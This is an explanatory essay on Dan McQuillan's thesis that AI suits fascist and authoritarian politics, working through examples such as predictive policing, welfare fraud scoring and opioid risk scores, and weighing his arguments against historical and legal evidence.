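# Dan McQuillan's argument that AI lends itself to fascist and authoritarian politics

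## Background and first argument: algorithms and the state of exception, 2015 to 2017

Dan McQuillan teaches critical AI, the study of AI's social and political effects, at Goldsmiths, University of London. He argues that AI suits far-right and authoritarian politics. His Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, lists a doctorate in experimental particle physics, websites created with asylum seekers, and digital jobs at Amnesty International and in the National Health Service. His 2022 book *Resisting AI* sets out the mature form of his thesis, that AI lends itself to fascist solutions without being fascist itself. He argues that it makes sorting people, and shutting some of them out, an easy response to a social crisis. He calls the resulting drift "fascization".

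McQuillan's thesis began in 2015 as an argument about what happens to legal protection when institutions act on predictions about people. He drew on machine learning and legal philosophy.

### How a classifier works

Most of the systems McQuillan had in mind are classifiers, programs that assign each case to a class. They use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* (McQuillan, 2017) gives the example of a hospital that wants to sort tumours into malignant and benign.

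Someone first chooses the features, which are the measurements used to represent each case. With two features, such as the patient's age and the tumour's length, each case becomes a pair of numbers (a vector) that can be plotted as a point on a graph. Real systems may use thousands of features, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. The past cases also have labels, because doctors already know which tumours were malignant.

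Logistic regression, the method in McQuillan's example, gives each feature a weight, adds up a score and squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$z = w_1 \cdot \text{age} + w_2 \cdot \text{length} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The starting weights are arbitrary, so the first probabilities are bad. Training changes the weights to minimize or maximize a single number, called the objective function. For logistic regression, this is usually the average penalty across all cases, where the penalty is $-\log p$ for a malignant case and $-\log(1-p)$ for a benign one. A confident wrong answer therefore gets a large penalty, and a confident right one gets almost none. The program adjusts the weights, recalculates the average penalty, and repeats until it stops falling.

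Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces weights of 0.05 per year of age and 1 per centimetre of tumour length, with $b = -5$. A 60-year-old with a 3 cm tumour then scores 1, a probability of about 0.73. A 40-year-old with a 2 cm tumour scores −1, a probability of about 0.27. If the hospital treats every probability above 0.5 as malignant, the decision boundary is the line where 0.05 × age + length = 5. The hospital then labels every tumour above that line "malignant", including the benign ones.

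This procedure finds the line that best fits past cases without referring to what causes cancer, and McQuillan's worry starts there. Some methods produce more opaque results than others. Anyone who has the weights of a small logistic regression can see why it classified a case as it did. A neural network's intermediate layers form their own features, and its engineers often cannot say what those features represent.

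### Agamben's state of exception

The legal idea comes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's *State of Exception*, first published in Italian in 2003. A state of exception is a condition in which law and rights are suspended while state power still acts. Agamben's main modern case is the German decree of 28 February 1933, which suspended the constitution's guarantees of individual liberty. Nobody ever revoked it, so in legal terms the whole Third Reich was a state of exception lasting twelve years. He also cites the later detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, describing its inmates as "neither prisoners nor accused". He holds that a government can create a state of exception without declaring one.

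"Force of law" is an old legal term for decrees that are not statutes but bind people as statutes do. Agamben argues that in the state of exception this force separates from the law, so valid norms remain in place without effect while acts that are not law acquire its force. McQuillan shortens this to "force-of".

Agamben also denies that Hitler and Mussolini were dictators in the technical sense. A Roman dictator was a magistrate who received his power from a law. Hitler was a lawfully appointed chancellor, and his regime left the Weimar constitution in place while it built a second, informal structure beside it. McQuillan generalises this to the fascist states of the 1930s, which he calls "dual states". The point matters to him because it means that a country with a constitution in force and no dictator can still be exposed to this kind of power.

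### From databases to pre-emption

*Algorithmic States of Exception* (McQuillan, 2015) begins with Edward Snowden's leaks about American and British surveillance. McQuillan thinks the leaks drew attention to the spy agencies and away from advertising companies, whose ordinary business collects data on a similar scale. His main subject is the "apparatus", a term he borrows from Michel Foucault for databases, administrative procedures, laws and institutions considered as one arrangement.

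McQuillan starts with databases. A relational database, the standard kind for decades, keeps data in tables with columns fixed in advance, so its designers have to anticipate the questions they will ask. The newer "NoSQL" databases drop the fixed tables and can keep everything known about a person in a single document, whose contents may change at any time. Analysts can then ask questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. His example is a search of users' profile photos by eye colour.

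This looseness helps with prediction, because data-mining software can look for correlations across whatever the database holds and machine learning can apply them to new cases. Prediction allows pre-emption, in which an institution acts on a forecast to limit what a person can do next. The institution can act on a correlation without proving anything against the person, and some of the people affected will be false positives. McQuillan expected the practice to spread through "algorithmic regulation", a proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and others that governments should address social problems with the kind of feedback loops that Google and Facebook use against spam.

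McQuillan then drew on Agamben's idea of the state of exception. Facebook's software could exclude users for crossing a statistical threshold, and they got no real explanation and had nobody to appeal to. The payday lender Wonga used thousands of data points, some from Facebook, to decide on loans. McQuillan foresaw "continuous partial states of exception" made up of many such limits and exclusions. He distinguished software that advises on the supervision of parolees, which works within a legal process, from the American "disposition matrix", a database of terrorism suspects that he linked to the rise in drone strikes under President Obama.

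McQuillan concludes that privacy and data-protection law may be useful as a tactic but is "futile as a strategy". Predictive algorithms hide the inference, so nobody can weigh the evidence openly as due process requires. More fundamentally, he says, a state of exception dissolves the boundary between public and private that such law depends on. He therefore looks for resistance outside the law, in the hackers of Anonymous and in "cryptoparties", where volunteers teach one another encryption. His historical models are medieval heretics and the eighteenth-century food rioters who seized grain and sold it at a price they thought fair. His later work continues this search for self-organised alternatives with people's councils.

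### The no-fly list and the heat list

The paper relies on two American cases. One is the no-fly list, which the government's Terrorist Screening Center compiles. People usually find out they are on the list when an airline refuses to board them. Officials obstruct their questions, and they can only learn whether they have been removed by trying to fly again. The list is a strong example of pre-emption but a weak example of algorithmic prediction, because the official test for listing was reasonable suspicion based on stated facts, and McQuillan gives no evidence that a trained model chose the names.

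Chicago fits McQuillan's argument better. In 2013 the city's police had a computer-generated "heat list" of people likely to be involved in a shooting, which McQuillan says contained 420 names. A police commander visited the people on the list to warn them, and one man feared that his neighbours would take him for an informer. When critics accused the police of discriminating against Black residents, officials cited the mathematics in their defence.

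A year after McQuillan's paper, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the pilot by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, found that the first model was very simple. It estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide *victim* from two counts: how many people arrested alongside that person had later been killed, and how many such victims were linked to the person through one further arrest. Police staff then edited the results by hand to produce a list of 426 people. An ordinary table could hold those counts, so the model apparently did not depend on the shift to flexible databases.

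District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do about them. Saunders and colleagues followed the listed people for a year and compared them with a statistically weighted group of similar people who were not on the list. Being listed made no measurable difference to anyone's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but they had already been falling before the list was introduced. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure rests on nine arrests against five. The researchers' best explanation, which came from the police, was that officers looked for suspects after a shooting by going through the list, even though it was a forecast of who might be killed.

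The evaluation also shows that a person with a high relative risk can still have a low absolute risk. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average Chicagoan, but only three of the 426 were among the city's 405 homicide victims that year. The developers reported better results for a later version, with 29 per cent of its top 400 subjects involved in gun violence within 18 months. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the implementation more than the idea of predictive policing.

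The programme grew anyway. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The police scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, so a driver arrested for speeding could have a score while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. An arrest counted even if a court dismissed the charges or acquitted the person. People who received a police warning because of their score could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. Nobody updated the scores for nearly two and a half years, and the inspectors judged them unreliable as a basis for police work. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out.

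Much of this supports McQuillan's argument, especially the penalties that could follow from arrests without convictions. Robert McDaniel, the man who feared for his reputation, had a record of nothing worse than cannabis possession and illegal gambling, according to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*. People in his neighbourhood did come to think he was an informer, and gunmen shot him on two occasions. The evidence for their motive is largely McDaniel's own account, but if he is right, the police visits helped bring about what the model had predicted.

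The Chicago record gives less support to McQuillan's account of opacity. People can understand two counts of arrest links. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil-liberties group, complained that the police would not say which factors put people on the list and that they called the method just "math". The method was obscure because of an ordinary refusal to disclose it, which a disclosure rule could have fixed.

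### Is an opaque decision a suspension of law?

McQuillan's conclusion requires that these decisions escape legal control, not only that they cause harm, and the no-fly list is a problem for that claim. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that the government had violated listed travellers' right to due process by giving them no meaningful way to contest their listing. It ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and why, so that they could answer with evidence. The government did not appeal, and promised to extend the new procedure to others. No court could have made that order in a space without law. The travellers had suffered something the law forbade, whereas Agamben saw detention at Guantánamo as beyond all legal control.

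McQuillan's argument has some support. Courts dismissed such challenges on jurisdictional grounds until 2012, so for years the remedy was of little use. On Chicago, Saunders and colleagues note that no court had reviewed the practice of using predictions to select members of the public for extra police attention. But remedies are often slow or missing even where the legal order is still in force. If every binding decision made without disclosed reasons counts as an exception, then so does a detective's choice of whom to follow, and the concept no longer identifies anything particular to algorithms. The Facebook case fits the concept even less well, because a company that closes an account under its terms of service has not suspended any law.

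His claim that prediction makes due process impossible in principle also looks too strong. The Chicago police could have explained their first model in a short letter. The claim is more plausible for a deep neural network, because an agency might disclose everything it holds and still be unable to give a reason that the person could rebut. His narrower claim, that privacy and data protection are weak defences against prediction, is more convincing. *Latif* lends it some support, because the plaintiffs won on their interests in travel and reputation, and privacy played no part in the ruling.

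McQuillan's argument also has to connect states of exception to fascism. *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* objects that a state of exception, because it suspends every legal standard, can lead to a liberal democracy as easily as to a totalitarian state. If so, showing that algorithms create exceptions does not show that they favour the far right. The 2015 paper offers little on this question beyond a historical warning that tabulations on IBM's Hollerith punch-card machines played a part in Nazi crimes.

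In the 2017 paper, McQuillan argues that data science revives the neoplatonism of Copernicus and Galileo, a belief in a hidden mathematical order superior to experience. He calls this neoplatonism "machinic" because data science's predictions act directly on people. He fears that officials who follow these predictions will slip into what Hannah Arendt, writing about the Nazi functionary Adolf Eichmann, called "thoughtlessness", though he adds that fascism itself is not his concern in the paper.

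## The 2019 essay: optimisation, exclusion and the far right

In a 2018 paper, McQuillan proposed "people's councils", assemblies where people could contest the decisions that machine learning makes about them. He wrote that the methods themselves were not inherently bad or dangerous. By the following spring his position had changed. He opened a talk at Goldsmiths on 1 April 2019, *Towards an anti-fascist AI* (McQuillan, 2019), by saying that AI is political partly because of the tendencies of "the technology itself". The essay version, published by openDemocracy under the same title, omits that opening. He returned to the idea later that year in a longer chapter, *Non-Fascist AI* (McQuillan, 2019), where he warned of the technology's "inherent characteristics".

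The shift is smaller than those phrases suggest. In 2018 McQuillan already held that machine learning is not ethically neutral, and in 2019 he still traced the danger to a "resonance" between how AI computes and the politics around it, in which each strengthens the other. His political claim changed more. In 2017 he had said fascism was not his concern, but in 2019 he argued that AI overlaps with the politics of the far right in particular.

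### The argument in six steps

McQuillan writes in short, dense paragraphs and leaves readers to work out some of the connections between his points. The following is a rough summary of his argument, using the chapter to fill in those gaps.

1. After the financial crisis, public services had less money and more people needing help. AI promises to direct what is left to wherever trouble will arise, so nobody has to question the austerity.
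2. To train such a system, someone has to reduce a social question to one objective function. The result ranks people as deserving or undeserving.
3. Officials cannot trace the calculation back to reasons, so they stop questioning it and become "thoughtless" in Arendt's sense.
4. The system works from differences between people. Conditions that everyone shares have no predictive value, so they drop out, and the political causes of the problem drop out with them.
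5. The problem now looks like a matter of individual characteristics. Right-wing populists also reduce social problems to people's supposedly innate traits, and exclude them on that basis.
6. AI therefore offers an easy way to carry out far-right policies, whether the far right governs or a government is only appeasing it.

McQuillan adds that AI's way of optimising "matches exactly" the neoliberal faith in free markets, since both are supposed to reach the best outcome by adding up many separate signals. The likeness is limited, because a welfare department chooses its objective function in advance, which is closer to central planning than to a market, where nobody chooses the overall goal. But the point about austerity does not depend on the analogy, since a department that has to make cuts has an obvious reason to want a cheap way of deciding where they fall.

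The claim about thoughtlessness is harder to assess. McQuillan uses the term to mean that people cannot criticise their instructions, do not reflect on the consequences, and believe they are carrying out a correct ordering. He calls this "a form of everyday fascist thinking", even where no far-right regime is involved. He does not expect a "human in the loop", an official who approves each decision, to help much, because that person will end up serving the institution's interests.

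There is some evidence for this. Chicago's police seem to have unreflectively used a forecast of murder victims as a list of suspects. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument that front-line decision-makers may ignore predictions that conflict with their own preferences. McQuillan's description also fits any clerk who applies a paper rule without thinking, so the word "fascist" adds little here unless every unreflective bureaucracy counts as fascist.

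### A fraud detector, with and without errors

An invented example shows what McQuillan means by ranking. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, and that a model catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

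Of the 1,070 people flagged, 990 (about 93 per cent) are innocent. The model is still informative, because a flagged claimant is about seven and a half times as likely as the average claimant to be a fraudster. But fraud is so rare that even a modest error rate among the innocent produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the department stops payments before investigating, it harms about twelve innocent people for every fraudster it catches.

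In the openDemocracy essay, McQuillan says that the usual objection, outrage at false positives, misses the underlying problem, which is optimisation for "a single idea of what is for the best". On this view, the problem would remain even if the model made no errors and flagged exactly the 100 fraudsters.

The department still chose to look for fraud. Suppose another 1,500 claimants receive less than the law entitles them to. The perfect model does nothing for them, because nobody trained it to find them. Because the model is always right about fraud, staff also have less reason than ever to ask whether fraud was the right thing to look for. And using the model reduces the problem to 100 dishonest people, leaving out whatever made them dishonest.

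This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but it also applies to a team of human fraud investigators. The same mathematics could also find the 1,500 underpaid claimants. McQuillan could reply that a government trying to save money will rarely ask for a model that does this. That is plausible, but then the problem is the government's aims more than optimisation. The errors matter too, because the difference between the two models is enormous for the 990 innocent people.

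Other scholars have reached similar conclusions about predictive scoring without mentioning fascism. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that people should treat such systems as illegitimate by default, because recurring flaws cancel their claimed benefits. A developer can still defend a system by showing how it avoids those flaws, so the error-free detector might count as legitimate. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) is closer to McQuillan's position, holding that systems that predict which students will drop out reproduce structural injustice however accurate they are.

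### Do shared causes disappear?

The claim about shared conditions is the best part of the essay, and simple algebra bears it out. Suppose that every claimant's benefit falls £50 a month short of the rent, and that 80 of the 100 fraudsters would never have cheated otherwise. With two ordinary features and the shortfall, a logistic regression gives claimant $i$ the score

$$z_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + (50\,w_3 + b)$$

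The bracket is the same for everybody, so it cannot change anyone's place in the ranking, and training cannot separate the effect of the shortfall from the constant $b$. The model can identify all 100 fraudsters perfectly without indicating that a higher benefit would have prevented 80 of the frauds.

Epidemiologists have known about this blind spot for decades. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, showed that when a whole population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, studies comparing individuals will miss the cause and find only markers of susceptibility. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, such studies would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, adds the example of unclean water. Comparing children within one village might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing villages might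 lead to a clean supply.

Marmot's example also shows how to get around the problem. If benefits are higher in another region, the department can pool data from both regions and include the benefit level as a feature, which the model can use because it now varies. So machine learning misses a shared condition only when that condition doesn't vary in the data. The deeper problem is that a department trying to identify who is affected has no reason to collect data that would explain why.

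McQuillan concludes that AI should help to raise up whole populations instead of targeting individuals. Researchers have since compared the two approaches, with mixed results. In a mathematical model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), individual targeting beats aid to whole groups only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends that model. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used more than 40 features to score middle-school pupils' risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state never gave schools guidelines on how to act on the scores, and collected no systematic data on what schools did in response. Perdomo and colleagues studied the system and found that modelling each pupil's risk did no better than targeting on a broader scale.

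Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, got a different answer for eviction prevention. They compared canvassers who visit every home in the worst neighbourhoods with canvassers who visit only high-risk homes, and fitted their model to court records from St. Louis. Although St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, targeting individual homes reached considerably more high-risk households, partly because those households were more scattered than the city's segregation would suggest.

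This counts against a general rule that targeting is the wrong approach, and it shows that a ranking can also be used to decide whom to help. But all of these comparisons assume a fixed budget, so they cannot show whether it would be better to raise the budget or to change the conditions that put people at risk, which is what McQuillan wants.

### Two senses of "innate"

McQuillan links statistics to the far right in a single sentence. He says that AI simplifies on the basis of "data innate to the analysis", and that right-wing populism excludes people for their "innate characteristics". As it stands, the inference depends on two different meanings of "innate". Data are innate to an analysis if the analysis already contains them, while a characteristic is innate to a person who was born with it. The fraud model might use rent arrears, changes of address and late forms, which are all in the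 data but which nobody is born with.

Rose's work suggests a better version of the argument. When shared causes are left out, only differences between individuals remain, and a careless reader will mistake them for the explanation. The smoking example shows how this can lead to a false claim about inborn nature.

The repair only partly supports McQuillan's argument. It depends on someone misreading a predictive model as a causal explanation, and that person may just as easily conclude that the flagged claimants made bad choices, a view also held outside the far right. McQuillan himself described the misreading this way in 2018, when he wrote that institutions would treat patterns of life as personal decisions and divide people into "us and them".

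His claim that AI makes exclusion easy to administer does not depend on the word "innate". He expects algorithms to become the easiest way to run a "hostile environment" like the one Theresa May created in Britain to target immigrants. His 2018 paper contains a more direct example. In July 2017 the American immigration agency ICE invited technology companies to discuss a vetting system that would estimate an applicant's probability of becoming "a positively contributing member of society" and predict whether the person would commit crimes or terrorist acts. This fits the idea of resonance well, because officials who already wanted to keep people out sought machine learning for that purpose. The example is evidence of demand for such a system, but it does not show that the system would work.

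### IBM and the Nazi state

McQuillan asks whether the big AI companies would refuse to serve a regime "seeking national rebirth through rationalised ethnocentrism", wording that echoes the historian Roger Griffin's definition of fascism. He cites IBM as a precedent, saying that in the 1930s the company and its German subsidiary, Dehomag, were "enthusiastically furnishing the Nazis" with Hollerith machines, which sorted and counted punched cards.

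McQuillan is right about IBM's business relationship with the Nazi regime. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, IBM owned 90 per cent of Dehomag from 1922, and Dehomag won the contract for the German census within months of Hitler coming to power in 1933. McQuillan's source is Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust*. The historian Saul Friedländer criticised the book in his review, *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* (2001), but accepted that Black had shown IBM's relentless pursuit of German profits. IBM's head, Thomas Watson, carried on even when it became clear that the system was helping the regime to register its victims.

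The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* states that the Germans and their collaborators found Jews through paper records and local knowledge. The machines were largely absent from Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where about 4.5 million of the six million victims lived. The headquarters of the concentration-camp system did use them from 1942, mainly to keep track of living prisoners and their skills, such as tailoring.

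Historians disagree about Germany itself. Friedländer thinks that lists made with the machines were probably the basis for deportations from the Reich and the territories it annexed. Kistermann's *Locating the victims* (1997) denies that the authorities used the census results in the Holocaust at all. In France, Friedländer notes, the Germans and the French police deported a much larger share of the foreign Jews than of the French Jews, most of whom escaped, and tabulating machines cannot account for that difference.

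IBM's technology could serve the American welfare state as well as the Nazi government. According to the Social Security Administration's *Early Automation Challenges for SSA*, IBM developed a new machine, the 077 Collator, for the Social Security programme, which had to issue numbers to 26 million workers. The collator went into use in early 1937, when Dehomag was supplying the Nazis.

A punched-card machine also sorts people by categories officials have already chosen. It does not learn a decision boundary or predict anything, so the case is little evidence of any tendency in machine learning. It is relevant to McQuillan's question, which was about companies, because IBM did not balk at the work. His other evidence, a photograph from Davos of Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro at lunch between the heads of Apple and Microsoft, is much weaker.

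### Galton, Pearson and logistic regression

McQuillan also claims that "Edwardian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson" developed the mathematics of correlation and logistic regression. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. McQuillan sees their work returning in genome-wide association studies, which search DNA for correlations with human traits and which racists cite as proof of a genetic hierarchy.

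McQuillan is wrong about logistic regression. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces the logistic curve to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who used it between 1838 and 1847 to describe population growth. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, introduced it to the statistical analysis of drug and poison tests in 1944. David Cox was among the first to develop it into a general method for yes-or-no outcomes, around 1960. The nearest link to Pearson is Raymond Pearl, who rediscovered the curve in 1920 and had once studied with Pearson for a year.

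Correlation did come from Galton, though in the Victorian period. *Francis Galton's Account of the Invention of Correlation* (Stigler, 1989) dates it to late 1888. Galton's example in *Correlations and their Measurement* (Galton, 1888) is that people with long forearms tend to be tall.

Whether eugenics was the motive is disputed. Clayton (2024), in *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, argues that Galton, Pearson and their successor Ronald Fisher used correlation to make eugenic policies seem to follow directly from the data. In 1904 Pearson correlated teachers' ratings of siblings, concluded that mental traits were hereditary, and called for a change in the relative fertility of "the good and the bad stocks". Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, argues that Pearson's methods grew mainly out of evolutionary problems posed by the zoologist Raphael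 Weldon. Pearson kept separate laboratories for biometry and eugenics, and took on the eugenics laboratory reluctantly, as a favour to Galton.

Magnello's case is strong for Pearson's statistics as a whole but weaker for correlation, where she grants that Galton influenced him. But even a thoroughly eugenic origin would not make correlation eugenic today, and hospitals use it for ordinary medicine. McQuillan can take from Clayton a warning about Pearson's habit of moving from a correlation to a policy without establishing a cause, which an official with a risk score can repeat.

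### From general intelligence to race science

McQuillan's chapter makes a further argument that is not in the essay. Some prominent AI researchers regard machine learning as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad intelligence at or above the human level. McQuillan thinks this belief reduces the mind to intelligence, and intelligence to IQ, which ranks people on a single scale. So-called race science uses the same scale to justify racial hierarchies, and he concludes that enthusiasm for AGI involves a similar habit of ranking people.

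McQuillan names no researcher who holds these views, and holding one does not commit a person to the next. Someone can expect AGI without thinking that IQ captures intelligence, for instance by defining AGI as a machine that can do a wide range of tasks. Someone can also use IQ tests without believing in a racial hierarchy, which requires further, false claims about groups. If the argument works, it applies to the culture of Silicon Valley and not to the fraud detector, which nobody needs to think of as intelligent.

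### Why McQuillan rejects the usual fixes

McQuillan considers several remedies and finds each too weak. He thinks removing bias from datasets leaves the core of AI unchanged. He considers a more diverse engineering workforce important but does not think it will transform the technology. He dismisses most AI ethics as public relations that keeps people calm while industry carries on. Fairness laws, he says, assume society is already a level playing field and so leave "perfectly legal injustices" in place.

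In a 2018 paper, McQuillan gives a more technical reason for doubting fairness fixes. The American company Northpointe sold software that scored defendants awaiting trial on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 42 per cent of Black people as medium or high risk, against 22 per cent of white people. Northpointe answered that its scores meant the same for both groups. Of the defendants who scored 7, 61 per cent of Black and 60 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When the groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect model can pass both tests. People have to choose between the tests, which McQuillan says requires a debate about values.

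The error-free fraud detector would pass both fairness measures, so a law that enforced those measures would allow it, yet McQuillan still objects to it. He is right that this kind of fairness is too narrow to address his complaint. Law could still be useful, because a legislature could turn the default proposed by Wang and colleagues into a rule and forbid predictive scoring unless the developer justifies it.

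### People's councils, the Lucas Plan and the Luddites

McQuillan wants the people affected by AI to make the decisions about it. In his 2018 paper, he proposes people's councils, which are face-to-face assemblies modelled on those of ancient Athens, where everyone has an equal say. Councils on the same subject, such as borders or social care, would link up through regional bodies of deputies whom they could recall. He says the councils should decide by consensus. He draws on feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people in disadvantaged positions can see things about a society that others miss.

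A council of benefit claimants could ask why the department is looking for fraud and not for underpayment. It might also raise the £50 shortfall, which every member would know about but the model could not detect. In 2019 McQuillan did not oppose AI as such, but wanted it to work on the features it normally leaves out because everyone shares them.

His example of organised workers is the Lucas Plan. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, asked their members what else the factories could make, and the answers included wind turbines, heat pumps and hybrid power packs for vehicles. McQuillan hoped that the protests then taking place at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, over military and police contracts among other things, would grow into something similar. Lucas's management rejected the plan, although many of its ideas have since become mainstream. The plan is good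 evidence that workers can think of better uses for their skills, but not that they can make an employer adopt them.

McQuillan suggests that communities might also have to resist, as the Luddites did when these English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s. He stresses that they opposed only machinery "hurtful to the Commonality", as a letter of March 1812 put it. He compares them to residents of Chandler, Arizona, who blocked Waymo's self-driving vans and threw rocks at them. A van had nearly hit one mother's child, and she complained that nobody had asked residents whether they wanted to be part of a test.

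Councils have precedents in psychiatry, where patients' councils won a hearing for patients' accounts alongside those of the professionals. That is a real gain, but much less than the power to switch a system off. A council might also make a harmful decision. Residents of a town could meet face to face, hear everyone out and agree to keep migrants away. McQuillan answers that only people who refuse both to dominate others and to be dominated can create a non-fascist AI. But if members must hold those values before they arrive, the protection comes mostly from the values, and it is unclear how much the council adds where people do not share them.

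## The 2022 book and its critics: what McQuillan means by fascism

In 2019 McQuillan used Griffin's definition of fascism without explaining it. He explains it in the introduction to *Resisting AI*, where he is also more careful about how he links AI to fascism. In *Why We Must Resist AI* (2023), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he said he had originally agreed to write a book called "AI for Good" but changed his mind as he noticed how well machine learning suited austerity.

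### Fascism, fascization and the apparatus

Griffin's short definition of fascism is "palingenetic ultranationalism". Palingenesis means rebirth. Fascists think the nation has become decadent and must recover a glorious past, a process that McQuillan says will inevitably be violent. Ultranationalists define the nation by membership of an ethnic community, not citizenship. McQuillan likes the definition because it saves people from looking for exact repeats of 1930s rhetoric.

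Fascist ideas also need a social crisis that ordinary politics seems unable to solve and a ruling class that decides fascists are useful. McQuillan takes the second condition from the historian Robert Paxton. On this account, fascists have never come to power through revolution, only when existing elites wanted them to prop up a failing order. In the publisher's podcast, ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future* (2022), McQuillan calls fascism a "foot soldier of the status quo".

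McQuillan treats AI as an "apparatus", by which he now means a layered arrangement of technology, institutions and ideology. In the earlier example of the fraud detector, the apparatus would include the model, the welfare department and the department's belief that cheats explain its shortage of money. He compares the effect of AI to "metapolitics", a term some on the far right use for changing the culture so that politics will follow. If a department sorts the deserving from the undeserving every day, people may get used to the sorting before any party proposes to take it further. McQuillan uses the word "fascization" for solutions that lead toward fascism.

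McQuillan denies any "deterministic link" between AI and fascism, and writes of the book that "it's not saying that AI is fascist". On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he argued that fascism is a political category, something people do together, so a technology cannot be fascist on its own.

In *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, McKane Andrus and joice tang (2022) explain McQuillan's idea of resonance by comparing it with an argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued that some technologies are inherently political because they need certain social arrangements, as a nuclear plant needs centralised administration. McQuillan adds that AI encourages a way of seeing the world, such as "us and them", and that its technical features affect who adopts it and what they do with it.

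Only part of Griffin's definition has a counterpart in a classifier. A decision boundary divides people, as an ethnic nationalist wants to do, but nothing in an objective function corresponds to national rebirth. McQuillan tries to fill this gap in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022), an article adapted from the book. He argues that people who accepted deaths among the frail during the Covid-19 pandemic were drawing on a deeper fear that a frail white population leaves the nation open to replacement by immigrants. His evidence is a newspaper comment that the virus might help the economy by "culling elderly dependents". The remark is callous, but its stated reasoning is about money, with no mention of ethnicity.

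Fascization also has no threshold. McQuillan told Tech Won't Save Us that Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, pays claimants the bare minimum and then cuts it to 70 per cent if they break a rule. A government can do that for decades without getting closer to fascism, or a successor can relax the rules. McQuillan offers no way to tell whether a cruel policy is leading towards fascism.

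McQuillan defines AI by what institutions do with it now, so he gives little space to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. He acknowledges that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell take its dangers seriously, but he thinks AI matters because it already deepens inequality. He also thinks a gulf separates deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) from human-like intelligence. His political argument does not depend on the claim about intelligence, because a department could also use a much more capable system to rank claimants, and might find the ranking easier to defend.

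### Necropolitics and rationing

The book's fourth chapter, "Necropolitics", takes its title from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who used the word for murderous colonial practices that survive in postcolonial states. McQuillan applies it to welfare and medicine in rich countries. Without anyone having to order a death, the state lets housing or healthcare run short, decides who gets what is left, and lets the others come to harm it could have prevented.

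AI contributes to this by rationing resources. As in the 2019 argument, a model treats the shortage as fixed and ranks people by their differences. People on the wrong side of the boundary then appear to be a bad use of resources, and McQuillan says their expendability comes to look "innate to the individual".

His best example is NarxCare, an American system that applies machine learning to medical and other records to give patients an Overdose Risk Score. Vets often prescribe opioids and sedatives for sick dogs in the owner's name, and the system has counted these prescriptions as the owner's. It has also used a history of sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. Hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. Many states make doctors and pharmacists consult such databases under threat of professional sanction, so a doctor who doubts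 the score takes a risk by ignoring it.

This fits his account of necropolitics well, since the patients who lose their medication often have the most complicated needs. It is much weaker evidence of fascization, because nobody involved was trying to purify a nation and the system's stated purpose is to identify patients at risk of misusing opioids.

McQuillan treats the pandemic as a preview of how states will ration in later crises, especially those caused by climate change. British guidelines in the first wave classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which gave them lower priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. AI had no evident part in this, and officials might have rationed care the same way if machine learning did not exist. McQuillan himself reports that researchers built hundreds of AI tools for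 Covid-19 and that none made any real difference.

### Poland's "LGBT-free zones"

From 2019, local councils in Poland passed resolutions against "LGBT ideology", and their areas became known as "LGBT-free zones". According to Samonig (2022), the zones covered almost a third of the country in 2020 and stigmatised LGBT people as a threat to Polish identity. Of the cases that George (2024) lists from McQuillan's chapter, which include refugee camps in Greece, the zones come closest to Griffin's definition, because the councils were defending a traditional idea of the nation against a group of fellow citizens.

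McQuillan worries about what would happen if officials used AI surveillance to enforce such zones. To enforce a resolution, they would need to know who is gay, which most people have never told the state. They could use a classifier to guess, based on what people buy, where they go and whom they know.

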